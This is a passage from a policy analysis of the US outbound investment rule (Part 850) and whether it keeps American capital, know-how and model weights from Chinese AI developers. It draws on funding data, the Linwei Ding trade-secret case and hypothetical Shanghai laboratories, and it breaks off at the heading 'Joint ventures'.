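Another provision suggests that Congress had technical knowledge in mind. The Act excepts transactions that are secondary to a covered deal, such as bank lending, payment processing and various contracts, but not contracts for "technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer." Suppose an American company forms a joint venture with the Beijing developer and signs a second contract to teach the venture's staff how to train large models. The exception wouldn't protect the teaching contract, but that alone wouldn't make it a covered transaction.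 It would also have to be one of the listed types of deal, be part of a scheme to evade the ban, or fall under a new type added by Treasury.

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule of construction* (2025), the outbound investment provisions don't negate the president's authority under IEEPA or other federal law. If a president used IEEPA, its information exemption would apply again. The Act, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also contains a narrower sanctions power. It lets the president stop Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies with significant operations in defence or surveillance technology, but it doesn't cover advice.

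*Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Treasury's October proposal would restrict investment in Chinese biotechnology but spare large drug companies' licensing deals with China. This suggests that Treasury still regards a licence as different from an investment. The treatment of drug licences is an imperfect guide to AI, because in many of those deals the American company is buying rights to a Chinese drug, so the technology comes to the United States.

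### Business help, know-how and weights

People who worry about investors helping Chinese AI companies may be thinking of business help, technical know-how, or model weights. Business help includes everything on Treasury's list, such as recruiting a sales manager or finding the next investor, and a person can do it very well without knowing how the model works. Technical know-how is knowledge of how to build and run models, such as how to choose the training data, keep a run on 10,000 chips going when some of them fail, or serve a million users cheaply. Model weights are a file, which a thief can take without learning how the owner trained the model.

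An ordinary venture investor has plenty of business help to offer and rather little know-how. Before investing, the New York fund will probably see a developer's test results, its planned spending on chips and a general account of its methods. If one of the fund's partners used to be an AI researcher, the partner may understand these very well. But a developer has good reason to keep the details from a fund that might back a competitor next year. (Whether funds with stakes in both countries carry information between them is a separate question.)

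The checks that Part 850 requires mostly move information from the Beijing developer to the US fund, because the fund has to ask how the developer trained its models. The fund can pass on American methods only if it already knows them.

An investor doesn't normally get access to a developer's model weights, even when the developer is American. A shareholder needs accounts and forecasts to judge an investment, and a director also needs to know about budgets, launches and serious risks. Neither needs the weights for this, and a sensible developer wouldn't give them a copy.

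Large companies that are both investors and business partners can have access to a developer's models that other investors lack. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and each runs Anthropic's models on its own machines to offer them through its cloud service. That access comes from the cloud contracts, and a cloud company with no shares could have the same arrangement.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the clearest public example of an investor with rights to weights. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) described a new agreement under which Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company. The agreement put a time limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research", meaning its confidential methods for developing models. That definition excluded model weights, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. The two companies evidently thought know-how and weights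 were different enough to need different terms.

Part 850 doesn't cover these investments because the developers are American. If Microsoft wanted to buy part of the Beijing developer, the rule would apply to it just as it applies to the New York fund. Microsoft knows far more about running large models, but the rule doesn't depend on how much technical knowledge an investor has.

### Evidence that investors passed on technical knowledge

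There is little public evidence that American investors have given Chinese AI companies important technical knowledge. Biden's order found that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" certain American investments, including their intangible benefits. Since the ability alone is enough, that finding could be true even if no investor had ever passed on a training method.

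A commenter complained that the draft rule rested on unsupported assumptions about China's government and companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury responded by quoting the order's finding, but didn't give an example of an investment that had caused harm. It may have classified examples, and a government doesn't necessarily need proof of harm before acting. But outsiders can't use the finding to estimate how often investors pass on know-how along with money.

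Some lawmakers worry about losing know-how, according to the Congressional Research Service, and their worry covers much more than venture capital. A manufacturer that builds a factory in China with a local partner has to teach the partner's staff how to run it, while a venture fund can own 10% of a developer for years without teaching its engineers anything. If American investment in AI does transfer know-how, it most likely does so through joint ventures and corporate investors.

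DeepSeek is some evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American investors' expertise. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that financed it, and had trained both V3 and R1 by January 2025. But it is one unusually capable company, and weaker developers may need more outside help.

### Would know-how help someone use stolen weights?

The best argument for connecting know-how to weight security is that a stolen model's value depends on what the thief can do with it, and running a large model cheaply takes skill. Suppose the Beijing developer steals the 300-billion-weight model from the earlier example and loads the 600-gigabyte file onto 16 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose also that the model uses all its weights for every token, so the chips have to read the whole file from memory each time. If each chip reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, this takes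 roughly 11 milliseconds, so the system produces at most 90 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $100.

A more skilled operator would answer many users at once. The chips can read the weights once and produce the next token for 64 users, which in this example takes hardly any longer than for one, so the cost falls to about $1.50 per million tokens. An adviser who taught the thief this technique would have made the stolen model about 64 times cheaper to run. Know-how would also help the thief train the model further or adapt it to different chips. On this argument, keeping knowledgeable Americans away from the Beijing developer makes anything it steals less valuable, which reduces its reason to steal.

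But the technique is public. vLLM, a free program that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2023, groups users' requests automatically. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed reports on how they design and train models. Both already run large models for many users, so they don't need a venture capitalist to explain how to do it.

Published research doesn't cover everything a thief might need to use stolen weights. The owner of a leading American model may have private methods for training it further, and the model may have an unusual design that free software can't run without changes. The thief would first need to know how the weights fit together, but the owner probably keeps the code that runs the model on the same systems as the weights, so someone who can copy one may be able to copy the other. If not, the next best source is an engineer who has worked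 on the model. The thief could hire one without an American investor, although a fund with good contacts might suggest candidates.

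## How much American money mattered to Chinese AI developers

The rule's effect on Chinese developers depends partly on how much American investment there was to stop. Americans invested quite a lot until about 2021, but much of that investment had ended before Part 850 took effect in January 2025. The best-known Chinese developers have since raised billions of dollars, mostly from non-American sources.

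### American investment before the rule

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found 2,299 deals, and 167 American investors had taken part in 401 of them, or 17%. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

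The $40.2 billion is the combined size of all funding rounds that included at least one American investor, though people sometimes quote it as the amount Americans invested. CSET couldn't tell how much of it was American. If a New York fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supply the rest, the total includes the whole $100 million. The American share was therefore below 37%, possibly far below. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in these rounds, they invested about $10 billion, or 9% of what the companies raised.

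Chinese investors were already the main source of money. In the deals without Americans, at least 71% of the value came from rounds with only Chinese investors. That is about $50 billion, or 45% of everything Chinese AI companies raised in the period. The rounds that Americans joined were larger, averaging about $100 million, compared with $37 million for the rest. American money may have made bigger rounds possible, or Americans may have preferred companies that were already raising a lot.

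A later count is somewhat suspect. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that 243 US investors put $40.29 billion into 474 Chinese AI companies through 760 deals between 2015 and 2023. CSET found practically the same amount of money in just over half as many deals, so the two counts probably don't measure the same thing. The CNAS dollar figure also looks too high for American money alone.

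The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) investigated five venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found that they had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies working on critical technologies, many of which aided the military or the surveillance state, and had also given them expertise. More than $1.9 billion went to AI companies, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received over $1 billion, roughly half of the AI money, according to Li's (2024) *US Lawmakers Accuse Five VCs of Investing in China's AI*.

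The committee's total includes only the five firms' own investments, while CSET's includes whole funding rounds. But the committee chose firms it already had reason to investigate, so its total can't show how much Americans invested overall.

Both counts may also miss money that reached China indirectly. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The Information, reports that American university endowments and other institutions put money into Chinese venture firms, such as Qiming Venture Partners and Matrix Partners China, which then invested in AI start-ups. A database that lists only the Chinese firm as the investor would show no American investor in such a deal. Part 850 now covers some of these stakes in foreign funds.

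Most of this money went to an earlier generation of AI companies. CSET's data end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. The totals indicate how much Americans once helped build China's AI industry, but they are poor evidence of how much its current leaders need American investors.

### Why the money dried up

Deals with foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. By 2023 the figure was roughly 20%. Even if it had later fallen to zero, almost two-thirds of the decline since 2018 would have come before Part 850 took effect. These figures cover investors from every foreign country and start-ups of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to American investment in Chinese AI.

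ChinaTalk attributes the fall to rising tension between the United States and China, but other causes overlapped with it. In late 2020 the Chinese government began a crackdown on the country's technology companies, which cut their value and made investors doubt that Beijing would let them grow. The crackdown also made exits harder. A venture fund eventually has to sell its shares, usually when the company lists or is bought, and many Chinese companies could no longer be confident of listing in New York. Exits have begun to recover, but PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) describes them as "selective and domestically anchored", which makes the recovery less useful to American funds.

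Sanctions were another risk. Some American investors had backed Chinese AI companies alongside SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that Washington later sanctioned. A fund that had seen this might reasonably avoid similar companies even where investing was still legal.

Investors also had almost 17 months' warning of the rule, since Biden signed the executive order in August 2023 and Part 850 took effect in January 2025. A fund that expects to invest in a company over several rounds has little reason to join the first if it may not be able to join the second. The rule therefore probably caused some of the decline in investment in late 2023 and 2024, which a simple comparison of investment before and after January 2025 would miss.

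To isolate the rule's effect, a researcher could compare American investors with European ones, and Chinese AI companies with Chinese companies the rule doesn't cover, such as consumer brands. The crackdown and the shortage of exits should have discouraged both American and European investors. General hostility between Washington and Beijing should have discouraged Americans from investing in consumer brands as well as AI. Suppose that after August 2023 European deals fell by 50% in both fields, while American deals fell by 60% in consumer brands and 80% in AI. American deals would then be at 40% of their earlier level in consumer brands but 20% in AI, and the researcher could estimate that the rule had halved American investment in AI.

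Such an estimate would still be shaky. American deals in Chinese AI are now so few that a handful could change the result. European investors might also avoid Chinese AI because they expect their own governments to copy the American rule, and the estimate would then understate the rule's effect.

Expected restrictions can also raise the fundraising figures. Herald Economy's *中 AI 기업들, 자금 조달 총력전…美 격차 좁히기* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese AI companies were racing to raise money for computing power and staff in July 2026, and that some observers thought they were preparing for further American restrictions. If the observers are right, the companies raised some of this year's money earlier than they otherwise would have.

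### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University AI Index figures cited in Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. In the first three months of 2026, Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion), up 185% from a year earlier, according to figures from the Beijing firm Zero2IPO Research, cited by OODA Loop. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* describes the same rise over the first half of the year.

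The Stanford and Zero2IPO figures use different definitions. Zero2IPO's growth rate implies that start-ups raised about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of Stanford's total for the whole year. The gap between the two countries may therefore be somewhat smaller than Stanford's figures suggest, though it is still very large.

None of these totals shows how much of the money is American. Treasury received roughly 100 notices in 21 months, which suggests that reportable deals are rare. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups in recent years, but that many still visit for several weeks at a time to meet founders. They are presumably still interested, so some American money might return if the rule ended.

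Chinese AI funding boomed in the second year of the rule, which shows that Chinese developers can raise a great deal of money without American investors. The boom might have been larger with them, so it doesn't prove that the rule had no effect.

### How the main developers raise money

The table shows the four best-known Chinese start-ups that develop large models. The values come from Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Most of the fundraising figures come from *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

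| Developer | Recent fundraising | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | About 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing; plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai | $95 billion |
| DeepSeek | About 50 billion yuan in June 2026; nearly $16 billion in October | $59 billion |
| Moonshot | About $7.5 billion in 2026, up to August | $30 billion |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong; seeking a second listing in mainland China | $17.7 billion |

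DeepSeek relied on money from its founder's hedge fund until June 2026, when it accepted outside investors for the first time. Jiang reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised in that round. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, the outside investors got only about 7.5% of the company for the other 30 billion. The largest outside investors were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

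DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July after Liang's remarks to investors leaked (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). By October it had raised nearly $16 billion more from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). The two rounds total about $23 billion.

An American fund probably couldn't have joined DeepSeek's June round even without Part 850. Several market participants told the Chinese business magazine Caixin beforehand that the round was closed to foreign investors, in a story that Global Neighbours reposted. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek or the Chinese government wanted to exclude them. The American rule might have contributed by making American investors not worth the trouble, but it doesn't explain why Europeans were excluded too.

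DeepSeek had another reason to raise the money besides buying chips. A venture capitalist told Caixin that one aim was to offer staff shares, because competitors that were going public could lure them away. An outside investment sets a price for those shares, and a Chinese investor can do that as well as an American one.

Moonshot is still private and has raised money repeatedly. In June it was seeking $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation in its third round in six months (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). Zhipu and MiniMax rely more on the stock market.

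Alibaba and Tencent used to pay for AI out of their profits from shopping, games and advertising, but those profits no longer cover it. Alibaba's investment spending rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 listed Chinese companies, reports that the combined free cash flow (what is left after running costs and investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

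Some of the capital that now replaces American money exists because of earlier American investment, which Part 850 can't undo. ChinaTalk notes that firms such as Goldman Sachs and IDG helped fund Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu early on. These companies now back several of China's leading AI start-ups. ByteDance, which received over $1 billion from the firms in the House committee's report, is adding more to Chinese AI spending this year than any other company that Rhodium Group tracks.

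### What Americans can buy after a listing

A Hong Kong listing changes what Americans can buy. They can't buy a private stake in Zhipu, for example, but they can generally buy its listed shares if no separate sanctions apply. The 2026 proposal wouldn't change this.

An American who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, so the company gets nothing directly. But more buyers mean a higher share price, which lets the company raise money later by selling a smaller stake. At its June value of $95 billion (about 640 billion yuan), Zhipu could raise its planned 15 billion yuan by selling 2.3% of itself. If its shares were worth half as much, it would have to sell 4.7%.

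A listed company can also raise money by selling new shares. Huxiu reports that Alibaba announced a sale of HK$80 billion of new shares (about $10 billion) to pay for AI, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong. If Americans bought a fifth of them, Alibaba would receive about $2 billion from them, two-thirds of the minimum that the House committee traced to all five venture firms.

If the rule's purpose is to keep American money from Chinese developers, the exception for publicly traded shares is probably its largest gap. Treasury would answer that it cares more about the help investors give than about their money, and a pension fund that owns 0.1% of Alibaba gives no help. The gap is growing as more developers list their shares, and DeepSeek is preparing to do so. For a successful developer, the ban on American money therefore mostly covers the years before it lists.

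### Money or chips

Money helps a developer train larger models only if it can buy more chips with it. Suppose a developer has M dollars to spend on computing for a year, each chip costs p dollars a year, and it can obtain at most Q chips because of export controls and limited production. Then the number of chips it uses is

chips used = min(M / p, Q).

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, one chip costs about $17,500 a year. A developer with $1.5 billion that can get only 50,000 chips would spend about $880 million on them, so it could lose $300 million of American investment and still use all 50,000. If 100,000 chips were available, it could afford about 86,000, and losing the $300 million would cut that to about 68,000. Restricting American capital therefore does much more when chips are easy to get than when export controls are working well.

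The evidence on which limit matters more is mixed, and it has changed during 2026. In May, Liang reportedly told investors that computing power was the main gap between Chinese and American developers. He put DeepSeek's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, about a tenth of what the leading American developers had. He also thought that factory capacity was the main obstacle for Chinese-made AI chips. These remarks come from a leaked transcript, Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. Software transcribed the recording, so the numbers may be wrong.

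If they are right, DeepSeek was far shorter of chips than of money after its June round. Renting 20,000 chips costs about $350 million a year at the same price, so the $7.4 billion it raised would have paid for 21 years. But Liang reportedly hoped to spend the money within six months, and DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building very large data centres, so he evidently expected to find many more chips.

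But Liang has also complained about money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". This doesn't necessarily contradict the transcript, since scarce chips are also expensive. The Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT has been raising its prices for months and refused to lower them even for Huawei, one of its largest customers, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). When supply is fixed, extra investment partly goes into pushing up prices like these.

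By September, Rhodium Group thought chips were becoming easier to get because Chinese factories were producing more and Nvidia's H200 chips were reaching China. It expected the 13 companies it studied to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 17% of what American companies were spending on data centres. Stan reports that revenue from the 13 companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of their expected spending. Logan Wright, a co-author of the study, told The New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips.

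Wright may well be right about financing as a whole, but American venture capital is a small part of it. An extra $2 billion a year from American funds would equal 1.4% of the $139 billion. The main sources are share sales, bank loans and the cash that Chinese technology companies earn from their other businesses, which depend much more on China's stock market and consumers than on Part 850. In November, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which will probably make chips a tighter limit than financing again for a while.

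### How much the rule slows a leading developer

One reason American backing may be hard to replace is the size of the American market. If American investors had put 5% of their 2025 AI investment into China, that would have been $14.3 billion, more than all the private AI investment that Stanford counted there. American firms also brought what ChinaTalk describes as a philosophy of high-risk investment in stages, in which a fund backs many unproven companies and gives more money to those that do well. Chinese state funds tend to be more cautious. American backing also adds credibility.

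The counterargument is that the leading Chinese developers already have more investment offers than they need, because investors are competing to fund them at high prices. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were together worth about $184 billion in June, roughly 90 times their combined annual revenue, which Huxiu put at about $2 billion. By Huxiu's account, Chinese developers are more expensive relative to revenue than their American peers.

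In a market like that, losing American bidders mostly means that founders sell their shares for a little less. If the absence of Americans lowered Moonshot's valuation from $30 billion to $27 billion, Moonshot would have to sell 7.4% of the company instead of 6.7% to raise $2 billion. It would still have the $2 billion and could train the same model.

The second case is stronger for now. DeepSeek apparently refused foreign money, Zhipu and MiniMax can sell shares to Americans through the stock market, and all three have trouble getting chips. Yap cites an estimate that the best Chinese models were only four months behind the best American ones in October, down from seven at the start of the year, and Part 850 was in force throughout that period. The rule probably slows a leading Chinese developer very little, and any delay is too small to see in these figures.

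American money could matter more if Chinese investors lose enthusiasm. Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, has fallen 43% since late July. Rhodium Group expects further growth in AI spending to depend on the stock market, and expects state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to the companies that train models. DeepSeek's October round suggests that the state will make exceptions for a national champion. But in a long downturn, a private company such as Moonshot might struggle without the American funds that could have kept it going.

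### How much it slows a small one

A small developer has fewer alternatives. According to Yap, early-stage venture capital in China is only just recovering from a three-year shortage, and state-directed funds prefer more mature companies. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing company, so has an interest in start-ups looking for new kinds of funding, but CSET's figures also suggest that Americans were most active in early investment. It found that 91% of American deals were at the venture capital stage, which includes the very first rounds.

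Small developers are also less likely to run into a shortage of chips, so when they lose funding, their computing falls almost in proportion. A start-up with $3 million for computing can rent about 170 chips for a year, and it can probably find that many. If a third of the money was going to come from an American fund and nobody replaces it, the start-up can rent only about 110.

Under Part 850, many Chinese AI developers can take American investment because they train only small models for civilian use. The flat ban in the 2026 proposal would cover them. It would change little for DeepSeek, in which Americans already can't buy a private stake, but much more for companies that have done little training so far.

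Still, the total effect on small developers may be modest, because American funds have already cut back so much. Some small companies also need little capital. Yap points out that start-ups can build applications on existing models and earn money from business customers, and Chinese developers publish strong models for anyone to download. The start-ups most exposed to a flat ban are those that want to train a new model of their own and have no famous founder or wealthy parent company. Most of them will fail whoever invests in them, but a ban could stop one that might have become as successful as Moonshot before it became known.

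## Ways US weights could reach a Chinese developer, and which of them the rule touches

The Beijing developer could get the San Francisco developer's weights without an American investor. It could hack into the company's servers, recruit an employee, buy a stake in the company, form a joint venture with it, or get the weights from one of its licensees. The Chinese government could order a subsidiary in China to hand them over. The San Francisco developer could also publish them. Part 850 directly restricts only some joint ventures and some new operations in China.

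*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the best-known catalogue of ways to steal weights. It lists 38 methods in nine groups, including hacking, physical break-ins, attacks on suppliers and the recruitment of staff. It also describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. Nevo and colleagues thought a developer would probably need help from US security agencies to reach that level.

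Developers have tightened their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 controls to protect its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weight files are so large that these limits make them slow to copy out. Anthropic designed the controls to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state-backed ones, so they left the case RAND considered hardest unsolved.

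### Break-ins

There is no public case of a Chinese developer or government stealing the weights of a leading American model by hacking. In the closest known incident, reported by The New York Times in July 2024, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

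The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights, since a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think tank's account of Chinese economic espionage, describes intrusions by hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese military as a regular part of the campaign against American industry. AI companies are very likely among the targets.

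Part 850 doesn't cover the theft of weights by hacking, because the hacker isn't making an investment. Computer-crime and trade-secret laws apply, but American prosecutors can rarely arrest someone in China. In practice, protecting the weights depends mostly on the developer's own security.

### Insiders and the Ding case

Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, so they don't have to break in to steal them. According to ITIF, Chinese state-owned companies have also used consulting firms and branches in the United States to hire people who know American companies' trade secrets.

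The most fully documented AI espionage case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google.

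Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024.

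The files described the technology Google uses to train and run large models: its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department doesn't mention model weights. Someone with Ding's files would have known a lot about how to build a data centre like Google's but would still have had to train a model.

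In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Unlike trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

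Judge Vince Chhabria found no adequate proof of that and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding of no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

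On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also imposed a fine, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

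On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus, including two of its funds. MiraclePlus runs a start-up programme that grew out of the Chinese arm of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. Ding had cited his experience with Google's internal technology in his application to the programme, and MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

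The legal basis for the sanctions is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that targets foreigners who take part in, benefit from or support significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian citizen and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of equity or debt in the five Chinese entities (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). They have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing dealings.

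China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It also denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

### What the rule would have meant for Ding's investors

An American who had joined MiraclePlus in backing Zhisuan in 2023 wouldn't have broken the outbound rule, because it didn't exist yet. The rule, Part 850, took effect in January 2025, almost ten months after Ding was indicted.

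If the New York fund received the same offer today, whether it could invest would depend on Zhisuan's plans. Business Today reports that the company proposed to train large AI models. If Zhisuan was raising the money to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the fund couldn't invest. If the training would use between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, the fund would have to report the deal.

Ding's promise to build a supercomputer could also matter, because Part 850 separately bans investment in Chinese companies that develop or sell supercomputers above a certain performance. But IANS describes Zhisuan's product as software that speeds up machine learning. If the company planned to develop only that, the fund might have been allowed to invest without filing anything. The 2026 proposal would ban the investment if the software counted as an SI system.

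These results would be the same whether or not Ding had stolen from Google. Any investor should worry about a founder who says he will copy Google's systems, but the legal reasons for refusing his offer come from trade-secret law and, since October, sanctions.

A ban on investing in Zhisuan would also have come too late to stop the copying. Ding had uploaded the files by April 2023, and MiraclePlus invested only after he had founded the company and applied to its programme. This timing doesn't show whether the hope of raising money encouraged him to steal.

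Part 850 might have applied to Ding if it had been in force. An engineer who acquires founder's shares in a Chinese company while in California counts as an American investor. If Zhisuan was doing work in a banned category, the rule would have barred Ding from taking the shares. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with ten for each count of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors could use the rule against an insider who starts a company in China, though they would have to prove that he knew what it prohibited.

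The sanctions target theft much better than Part 850 does. The State Department named Zhisuan for benefiting from stolen secrets and MiraclePlus for supporting the theft. But the sanctions came almost three years after Ding left Google, and the government could impose them only because it had discovered what he did.

### Buying into an American developer

If the Beijing developer tried to buy the San Francisco developer, CFIUS could block the purchase, allow it on conditions, or force the buyer to sell the company later. In businesses that deal in critical technologies, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, a say in important technical decisions, or access to technical information that isn't public.

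Weights and the code that runs them would normally count as that kind of technical information. CFIUS could let a foreign investor hold 5% of the San Francisco developer on condition that the investor had no access to the weights, and could require the developer to report on how it prevented that access. CFIUS therefore protects weights more than any other American investment programme does, but it can act only when there is a foreign investor.

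No public case involves a Chinese company trying to get a leading American model this way. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian AI chip start-up. If CFIUS objected to a Saudi fund's stake in a small chip company, it is very unlikely to let a Chinese AI developer buy into a leading American one.

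Part 850 doesn't apply here, because the money is coming into the United States.

### Opening a laboratory in China

The outbound rule matters most for weights when an American AI company itself goes into business in China, because the company is then the investor and may bring its own models. Treasury's list of covered deals includes forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner and building or buying operations in China.

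Suppose the San Francisco developer plans to set up a subsidiary in Shanghai, hire 50 engineers there, and give them access to the private model it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Part 850 would treat the subsidiary as a Chinese company because it would be set up under Chinese law, even though the developer would own all of it. Whether the developer may open the subsidiary depends on what work it plans for the engineers or knows they will do.

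If the engineers fine-tune the model for customers, they will be developing an AI system. The original training counts toward that system's compute, which puts it above 10^25 operations, so the San Francisco developer can't open the laboratory. If the engineers only run the unmodified model for Chinese customers, they probably won't be developing anything. In that case Part 850 doesn't apply, although a complete copy of the weights would be on servers in Shanghai.

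| What the Shanghai laboratory does | Where the weights are | Part 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model for sale | Shanghai | Banned |
| Fine-tunes the model over a remote connection and can't download it | California | Banned |
| Trains a separate model with 10^24 operations and keeps a copy of the private model for comparison | Shanghai | Reportable |
| Trains small civilian models with 10^21 operations and keeps the same copy for comparison | Shanghai | Not covered |
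| Runs the unmodified model for customers | Shanghai | Probably not covered |

The third and fourth rows assume that the new models don't learn from the private one. If they did, the private model's compute would count toward theirs.

Whether the rule applies has little to do with how exposed the weights are. In the second row, the file never leaves California, so the engineers would have to get past the company's security to take it. In the last row, anyone with control of the Shanghai servers could copy it. This broadly fits Treasury's aim of slowing AI development in China, since a laboratory that modifies a powerful model contributes more to that development than one that sells access to it. But an American company can comply with the rule and still put its weights at risk.

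The reporting duty wouldn't help much in the third row either. The notice isn't due until 30 days after the deal, and someone could copy the weights in an afternoon. The notice also doesn't have to cover whether the laboratory has access to American weights, although Treasury can ask further questions.

If the developer opened a banned laboratory anyway, Treasury could fine it and force it to sell or close the subsidiary, but neither step would retrieve weights that had already been copied. The rule therefore protects weights only by discouraging the developer from opening the laboratory.

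### Laboratories that already exist

The exception for existing subsidiaries allows a Chinese laboratory that was already developing large models before 2 January 2025 to keep doing so with its American parent's money. Part 850 does not separately prohibit the parent from sending weights to the laboratory.

Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had kept researchers there off the small teams with early access to GPT-4 and had restricted the laboratory's work on subjects such as quantum computing and facial recognition. Microsoft made these decisions before the outbound rule took effect, which suggests that the larger American companies have their own reasons to be careful, since they would lose far more from a stolen model than from a Treasury fine.

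The exception doesn't cover new work on Treasury's list, even at an office that opened before 2025. Suppose the San Francisco developer opened the Shanghai office in 2023 to sell software and now wants to turn it into a laboratory that fine-tunes the private model. If the change involves developing new operations or assets in China, it would be a covered transaction in its own right, and Part 850 would ban it.

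### Joint ventures

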